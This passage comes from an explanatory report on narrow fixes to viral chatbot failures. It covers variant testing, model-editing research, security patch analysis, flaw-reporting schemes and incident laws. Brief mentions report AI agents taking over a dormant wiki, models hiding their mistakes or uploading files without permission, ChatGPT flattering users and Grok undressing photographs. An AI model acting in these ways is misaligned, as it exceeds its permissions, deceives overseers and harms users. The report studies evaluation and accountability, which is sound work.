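The change from March to May is more certain than the success rate, because the tester used the same ten words both times and can compare each word's results. This comparison may also reveal changes that are not visible in the total. If "cranberry" went from 0 to 20 right answers while the other nine words together lost 16, the total would rise by only four, but the company might have patched "cranberry" as well.

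The 88-point gap would be less informative if the chatbot had already answered the variants correctly 95% of the time in March. Its success rate on them could then have risen by at most 5 points, so even a general fix would have produced a large gap. The variants should therefore be about as hard as the viral prompt was before the change.

The chatbot could still be failing sometimes despite its perfect score in May. If it fails at a rate f, the probability that it gets 20 answers right in a row is (1 − f)^20. This probability is 5% when f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), so by the usual 95% standard, 20 right answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. After 100 right answers in a row, the limit falls to about 3%, which would still allow up to about 30,000 mistakes if users asked the question a million times. These limits apply only to the wording and settings that the tester used.

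### Where the method comes from

Researchers developed much of this procedure before chatbots became popular. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the software engineering practice of checking what a system does with chosen inputs without looking inside it. Their method, CheckList, uses three types of test. A minimum functionality test collects simple examples of one skill, such as counting the r's in a list of words. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as rewording the question. A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the answer in a known way, such as adding an r to a word.

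CheckList can produce many examples from one template. For instance, filling gaps for a negation, a positive verb and a thing yields sentences such as "I didn't love the food." When Ribeiro and colleagues gave sentences like this to Google's commercial program for judging whether a text is positive or negative, it got 76.4% of them wrong. When neutral words came between the negation and the positive word, the programs sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 98% of the time. These programs are now old, but the results show why one or two successful examples are poor evidence that a program has a skill.

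Developers can miss such faults too. A team responsible for a commercial program of the same kind used CheckList and found new bugs, although it had already tested the program extensively.

Contrast sets, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, are similar to reversed variants. Experts make small edits to an existing test question that usually change its right answer. For example, if a model has to judge whether a description of a picture of two dogs is true or false, they might change "dogs" to "cats" in the description. The team did this for ten existing tests, and models did markedly worse on the edited questions than on the originals. Under the strictest score, a model gets credit only if it answers every version in a set correctly, so a chatbot that gets "strawberry" right but miscounts a misspelled version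 scores zero.

Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set can show that a model fails but cannot confirm that it has mastered the task, because nobody can test every similar input. Even a long list of variants has the same limit.

Research on model editing comes closest to a deliberate narrow fix, because it tries to change a single fact in a model's weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called ROME. Suppose a researcher wants a model to say that Seattle's Space Needle is in Paris. ROME treats part of one layer as a store of facts indexed by subject. It records the numbers this part receives when the model processes "Space Needle", and calculates what the part would have to output for the model to say "Paris". It then changes the part's weights so that this input produces that output, while disturbing other stored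 facts as little as possible.

Meng and colleagues judged their edits by three measures, which other researchers still use. They checked whether the model gave the new answer to the edited question, whether it also gave it to a paraphrase, and whether it still answered an unrelated question correctly. These checks correspond to the viral prompt, a rewording of it and a control. None corresponds to "cranberry", because an edit about one subject is not supposed to teach the model anything about others. An edit can therefore pass all three checks and still be a narrow fix.

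Ordinary further training can produce the same pattern. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025), models that had learned new answers through fine-tuning still gave those answers when the questions were paraphrased, while their unrelated knowledge barely changed. A tester who tried only rewordings of the "strawberry" question and a few unrelated questions could easily mistake such training for a general fix.

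### How far edits spread

Edits often affect questions they shouldn't. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods with negated prompts. In one of their examples, the edit makes a model say that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother language is English. The edited model should then not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". After edits to Llama-3-8B with the MEMIT method, the model gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts in one set of facts, but also to 69.4% of the negated ones.

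Language models often handle negation badly, so the edits may not be responsible for all of these errors. The result also varied greatly between sets of facts. In another set, the nine methods produced the new answer for only 4% to 8% of negated prompts, although the edits also succeeded less often there.

Liu and colleagues then asked models to judge whether the edited statements were true or false. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of direct questions in the first set of facts but judged only 37.3% of the matching statements correctly. The edit had mostly taught the model to produce the new words without treating the new facts as true.

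Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, found a similar weakness by offering models the old and new answers side by side. Edited models chose the new answer much less often than their scores on the usual tests suggested. Those scores also depended heavily on how the answers were produced. When Llama-3-8B, edited with a method called AlphaEdit, wrote the whole answer itself, it got 78.0% of the edited questions and 67.8% of rephrased ones right. The first figure rose to 96.2% under a common procedure that supplies the earlier words of the correct answer as the model writes. A chatbot gets no such help when people use it, so a tester should score complete replies that it writes itself.

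A newer study found more encouraging results for edits. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked edited models questions in an ordinary chat format and let them reply freely. The questions required the model to combine the edited fact with another one. For example, if an edit had moved the Space Needle to Paris, the model might have to name the country it was in. Earlier researchers had found that edited models did badly on such questions, but after edits with ROME, Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreeing with the new facts, up from 6.4 before. It usually reached those answers by reasoning step by step.

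Most replies received either full marks (56.7%) or none (24.2%). Another AI model graded them, but its grades closely matched those of human readers.

Follow-up questions about the same word are less useful for exposing a narrow fix when a model can reason from the corrected answer. If a company had changed only the stored answer for "strawberry", a capable model might also say correctly that the word has an odd number of r's, or more r's than "berry", but still miscount the r's in "cranberry". At least some variants of the question therefore have to use a different word.

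Other questions about the same word can also show whether a fix has introduced new errors. Ye and colleagues asked their edited models about other facts concerning the same subject. After edits with MEMIT, three models favoured the edited answer in 70% to 75% of these cases, up from 2% to 6% before. Questions about the edited relation with a different subject were much less affected, rising from 10% to 16% before the edits to 18% to 21% after. If a narrow fix to "strawberry" behaved in the same way, the chatbot might also say "three" when asked how many t's or b's the word contains, an error that a person who tested only the names of other berries would miss.

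The traces a narrow fix leaves also depend on how the developer trains the model, so outsiders should not expect every fix to leave the same ones. When Ye's team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the model favoured the edited answer on 88% of questions about other facts concerning the same subject and 92% of questions about different subjects. This fine-tuning was far less targeted than that in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*.

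A company that patches one viral failure after another may also cause gradual damage. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that a model's answers about related subjects became steadily less accurate as ROME made more edits to it. Controls should therefore include some questions close to the viral one and some unrelated to it.

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and no company has said it used such an editing method on a viral prompt. So the results are more useful as a guide to what testers should look for than as evidence about ChatGPT.

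### Unfair variants and leaked variants

The main weakness of testing with variants is that the tester chooses them. Suppose a chatbot counts letters correctly in 90% of words. Someone who tries 100 words will find about ten failures, and posting only those ten would make the chatbot seem unable to count letters at all, even if every screenshot were genuine.

Choosing variants because they fail can also make a chatbot seem to improve. Suppose a chatbot has a 50% chance of getting each of 40 words right, and a tester retests only the 20 or so it gets wrong. It will get about half of those right the second time, even if nobody has changed anything.

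The remedy is to choose the variants by a rule that doesn't depend on the answers, such as drawing them at random from all English words with three r's. Gardner and colleagues think it is fine to try a few examples on a model first to learn what is worth testing. But they keep this separate from writing the test, because watching a model's answers while editing questions biases the questions towards that model's quirks. For the same reason, variants chosen because ChatGPT fails them may make a comparison with Claude unfair.

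A company can patch published variants too, as Google may have done with the liver-test searches that the Guardian printed. The variants can also end up in the training data of later models. If either happens, a good score on those questions is weak evidence that the wider failure has been fixed.

A tester should divide the variants at random, publish one half and keep the other private. If the chatbot later improves only on the published half, it has probably learned those questions or received another narrow fix. Similar gains on both halves would be much better evidence of a general fix.

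Readers cannot check whether private questions are fair. The tester can partly address this by publishing a hash of the questions before the test and the questions themselves afterwards. The company receives the questions when the tester puts them to the chatbot, so they are no longer fully private. Each new round should therefore include some questions that the tester has never sent before, which are easy to produce with a template like those in CheckList.

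## What the cases share, and the argument for narrow fixes

In the table, "not tested" means that nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of variants after the change.

| Case | What the developer changed | Did it say so? | Did variants fail afterwards? | Who tested them | Did it publish a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gorilla" label in Google Photos (2015) | Blocked the label, later those of other primates | Yes, in outline | The block hides the answer, but photos of real gorillas failed | Wired, The New York Times | No |
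| Names in ChatGPT (2023–24) | Stopped replies containing a listed name | Only about "David Mayer", after users noticed | Yes, for a man who was not on the list | The man himself | No |
| Flattery in ChatGPT (2025) | Edited the system prompt, then restored an older model | Yes | Not tested | Nobody | Yes |
| Pictures of people in Gemini (2024) | Withdrew them, then relaunched with a new image model | Yes | Not tested since the relaunch | Nobody | Yes |
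| Undressed photographs in Grok (2026) | Required a subscription, then limited edits | Yes, without details | Yes, in 67% to 82% of attempts | Reuters | No |
| Glue and rocks in AI Overviews (2024) | Removed some answers, limited sources and triggers | Yes, in general terms | Not tested | Nobody | Yes |
| Liver tests in AI Overviews (2026) | Removed summaries from particular searches | No | Yes at first, but not some hours later | The Guardian, Storyboard18 | No |
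| Letter counting in Claude (2024–25) | Added an instruction to the system prompt | Yes, in the published prompt | Not tested | Nobody | In part |
| "Strawberry" in ChatGPT (2026) | Unknown | Announced only the result | Yes, on "cranberry" | TechRadar, 9to5Google | No |
| Car wash in ChatGPT (2026) | Unknown | Announced only the result | Not tested, but the viral prompt itself failed once | Nobody | No |
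| Goblins in GPT-5.5 (2026) | Barred the words in Codex, changed the training of later models | Yes, after users noticed | Yes, outside Codex; later models not tested | Arena | Yes |

Whenever outsiders tried variants or reversed variants after a change, the chatbot failed on at least some of them. This is weak evidence of how often narrow fixes leave the wider failure in place, because the table probably lacks successes. Journalists tend to retest a chatbot when they suspect a patch, and a repair that worked is less newsworthy.

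Developers fully explained the cause in four cases: Gemini's pictures, the glue and rocks answers, the flattery and the goblins. In all four, they also made a change that affected much more than the viral prompt. When they only blocked a word or a search, they gave no cause, perhaps because they didn't need to know it. Google could delete a label without knowing why its model confused people with gorillas, but OpenAI had to find the reward behind the goblins before it could remove it.

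Outsiders have done less testing of the fixes that companies explained than of those they didn't. Nobody has published a direct test of whether the relaunched Gemini handled historical requests, whether satire still got into AI Overviews, or whether OpenAI's later models stopped mentioning goblins. A detailed explanation may lead people to stop testing, even though it comes from the company itself.

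### What can be said for narrow fixes

A narrow fix can stop a harmful answer within hours. OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's system prompt overnight in April 2025, while its changes to training came too late to stop GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins. If a Google AI Overview might falsely reassure someone with liver disease, leaving it up until a better model is ready is hard to defend.

But a company can withdraw a feature just as quickly. Google paused Gemini's ability to make pictures of people the morning after the pictures spread, and OpenAI needed about a day to restore the older GPT-4o. Speed is therefore a reason to choose a narrow fix over retraining, but not over switching the feature off. The advantage of a narrow fix over withdrawal is that it preserves the feature's harmless uses. Grok's users kept those uses, but xAI took more than two weeks to introduce its first restriction, and Grok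 was still complying with most of Reuters' requests at the end of January.

Narrow fixes are also easy to undo. OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" about a week after Reddit users asked about it, and Anthropic deleted its line about the president once a newer model no longer needed it. But the "gorilla" block was still there after eight years. Removing it would take little work, but somebody at Google would have to accept the risk of another racist label for a benefit few users would notice. A block on a sensitive word can therefore easily become permanent, even if the company meant it to be temporary.

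The cases are good evidence that broad corrections cause errors elsewhere. Gemini drew Black Founding Fathers because Google had tuned the feature to counter a real bias in its training pictures. The flattering update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and a reward meant for one ChatGPT personality spread talk of goblins to the others. Narrow fixes cause errors too, but these are easier to foresee. Anyone at OpenAI could have predicted that a filter for "David Mayer" would block a teacher's class list containing that name, but hardly anyone would have predicted the goblins. This is a stronger reason to test broad corrections thoroughly before release than to avoid making them.

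### What can be said against them

A narrow fix removes evidence of the fault. Google had dismissed many of the Guardian's health examples as "incomplete screenshots", and after it removed the liver summaries, nobody could repeat the searches to check. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, points out that hosted software in general has this problem, because users often cannot see which version they are using and a fault may be impossible to reproduce once the company has fixed it. An effective general fix also removes evidence, but the loss is worse with a narrow one because the fault may still affect other people, who can no longer point to the famous example.

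Critics also argue that a company feels less pressure to fix the cause once the embarrassing example is gone. Google Photos fits this argument, because the block let Google avoid the question of whether its model had improved. The goblins are a counterexample, because OpenAI suppressed the words in Codex and also changed its training. It had a practical reason to change the training, since its models were learning the habit from text that earlier models had written. Nobody can know what Google would have done without its block, so the argument remains plausible but unproven.

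A narrow fix is more likely to mislead users when it corrects an answer than when it removes one. A user who sees ChatGPT count the r's in "strawberry" correctly, after OpenAI has announced that it can, may well trust its answer for another word, whereas someone who gets no AI Overview for a liver test has learned nothing false about Google's accuracy. None of the tests in the table measured what users believed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

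The last objection is that a patched question becomes a poor test. This is true, but publicity alone can spoil a question. No one has suggested that xAI patched the car wash question, yet Grok described it as a popular test. A company can at least avoid making this worse by not presenting success on the viral prompt as evidence of a general skill. OpenAI presented success on "strawberry" that way.

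Most of these objections are weaker if the developer publishes what it changed. Anthropic's line about the president was a very narrow fix, but anyone could read it and see that it covered only one fact. A company could do the same for a removed search summary by publishing a record of the old answer, the date of removal, and whether the removal covered one phrase or a whole subject.

### Why developers rarely discuss single removals

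Google says it does not comment on individual removals, and it does not seem to have explained why. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in spring 2026 and that officials had decided not to disclose it. OpenAI did give reasons that September, saying the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). By that reasoning, a developer would not need to disclose anything about most of the fixes in the table.

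Companies have explained more fully why they turn away reports of bad answers. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the policies of 264 companies selling AI products on reports of flaws from outsiders. Of these, 36% had no public channel for such reports, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI problems. Hallucination came up seven times in the policies, and six of those mentions ruled it out of scope.

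Eight companies said they excluded problems because they had too little demonstrable impact, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned faults that could not be reliably reproduced. Meta, for example, excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Faults are hard to reproduce in a system that answers partly at random, but a tester can deal with this by reporting a failure rate.

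OpenAI argued in the rules of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, that model safety issues are not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. The argument is sound for hallucination as a whole, but the company had already agreed to a direct fix for one bad output when it agreed to filter out ChatGPT's false statements about Brian Hood.

These companies could give better reasons for silence. A published list of blocked names would draw attention to people who may have wanted less of it, and a precise description of Grok's filters would help users get round them. But a company could withhold those details and still say that a block exists and roughly what kind of problem it covers.

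### How software security handles the same problem

A flaw in ordinary software goes through a more public process. The person who finds it reports it to the company or to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The flaw can then receive a number in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the center can issue these numbers, along with notes that warn affected companies and users.

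Researchers also check whether the patch is complete, and often it isn't. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero security team, reviewed 18 zero-days from the first half of 2022. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's makers can fix them. At least nine of the 18 were variants of previously patched flaws, and four of those nine were variants of zero-days from 2021.

Several of the failed patches look much like narrow fixes to a chatbot. For one flaw in Windows and another in the Chromium browser, developers closed the route used in the reported attack but left the underlying fault, so attackers reached it by a different route. Apple patched an iPhone flaw by checking that a size was below a maximum, but not that it was above a minimum. Developers fixed a flaw in WebKit, the software behind Apple's browser, in 2013 and accidentally undid the fix in 2016, so the flaw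 came back, as the "strawberry" failure did.

The problem extended beyond those six months. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* counts 17 variants among 41 zero-days in all of 2022, and Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) found that a quarter of that year's zero-days were closely related to flaws already made public. These figures cover only flaws that attackers used and somebody detected, so they don't show what share of all patches are incomplete. That share is probably much lower.

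Stone recommends four kinds of analysis. Root cause analysis identifies the underlying fault, so that the patch fixes more than the reported example. Variant analysis looks for similar faults elsewhere in the software. Patch analysis compares the proposed repair with the root cause, and Stone encourages companies to show the planned repair to the person who reported the flaw before releasing it. Exploit technique analysis examines how attackers use the flaw, so that developers can block the method too. Stone accepts that protecting users quickly can conflict with repairing the fault completely, and this conflict is also the main argument for narrow fixes to chatbots.

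So a public catalogue does not prevent narrow fixes, but it does let people trace them. Stone could match the Windows flaw CVE-2022-21882 to CVE-2021-1732, an older flaw whose patch had missed it. ChatGPT's mistake about "cranberry" was reported publicly in December 2024 and again in April 2026, but no record connects the two reports or shows what OpenAI did in between.

The comparison has limits. A security patch usually either closes a route of attack or leaves it open, while a chatbot fix may only lower the failure rate, so someone has to decide what rate is acceptable.

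### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Researchers have been trying to build something similar for AI. Participants in a 2024 workshop called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share the reports, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The workshop led to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues.

For their later proposal, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Most forms asked for the model's name but not its exact version or whether the person had used the app or the API, both of which a developer needs to know to reproduce a failure.

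Their own system, FLARE-AI, is an online form that accepts any kind of flaw, whether or not it has caused harm. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and turns the answers into a standard file that the user can send to several companies and databases at once. A single report on the car wash question, for example, could have gone to all four companies whose chatbots got it wrong in the original post.

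Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when its makers released it on 1 July 2026, and that it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. One of its routes sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center, whose experts can arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Even a fully working version would cover only the first half of what software security does, which is getting the report to the developer. The developer could still make a narrow fix and say nothing about it.

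OpenAI launched a bounty for safety problems on 26 March 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reports. General ways of getting round the company's content rules qualify only if they have a demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. According to OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, other flaws may earn a reward if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A dangerous medical answer might meet that standard, but a miscounted word would not. The requirement for discrete steps also favours problems that a company can fix narrowly.

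On 16 September 2026 OpenAI went further and published a framework for disclosing misalignment, which it defines as behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and reviewers decide whether to make it public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports target times of six business days for simple cases and 12 for those needing a minor investigation, with no fixed limit for complex ones. The first six reports covered problems such as models hiding their mistakes or uploading files without permission.

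The framework does not oblige OpenAI to publish every odd output. A future outbreak of flattery might qualify for disclosure, because OpenAI does not intend its models to flatter people, but the company would decide. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes a post in which OpenAI said that the industry has no common standard for such disclosures.

An industry alliance launched in July 2026 has proposed collecting incident reports from its members and flagging recurring failures. It had more than 120 member organisations by early August, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. No major chatbot developer appears to publish a record of its fixes to ordinary wrong answers.

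### Whether the law requires a report

Most viral failures fall far below the thresholds in new laws on AI incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents only for high-risk AI systems, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The Act applies that label mainly to particular uses, such as screening job applicants, so it usually wouldn't cover a general chatbot or a search summary.

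The EU's code of practice covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a serious incident can be a death, grave physical or mental harm, an irreversible breakdown of critical infrastructure, or a major security breach such as the theft of a model's weights. Companies must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and take corrective action, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the code is voluntary.

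The mental health crises during the months when ChatGPT flattered its users, three of which ended in death, are the kind of harm the code describes. Some of Grok's images might also qualify if they severely harmed the people in them. In both cases a regulator would have to show that the model contributed to the harm, and the New York Times' reporting on ChatGPT did not prove this. A misleading liver summary would qualify only if somebody could show that a patient had relied on it and come to serious harm.

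California's SB 53 is narrower, and nothing in the table comes close to an incident that must be reported under it. Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or sooner if people are in imminent danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists among these incidents a catastrophic risk that has materialised and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. An online summary, *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or crimes a model commits on its own.

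New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so it would not cover those failures either. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours, as the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains.

Even a qualifying report in California would not inform the public as a security advisory does, because people cannot obtain it through records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), companies' trade secrets may be blacked out before the reports reach legislators and the governor. Starting in 2027, the state's emergency services office will publish its own report on incidents.

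Regulators have instead taken up some of the failures in the table under privacy and online safety law, but only after someone outside the company complained about them or reported them publicly.
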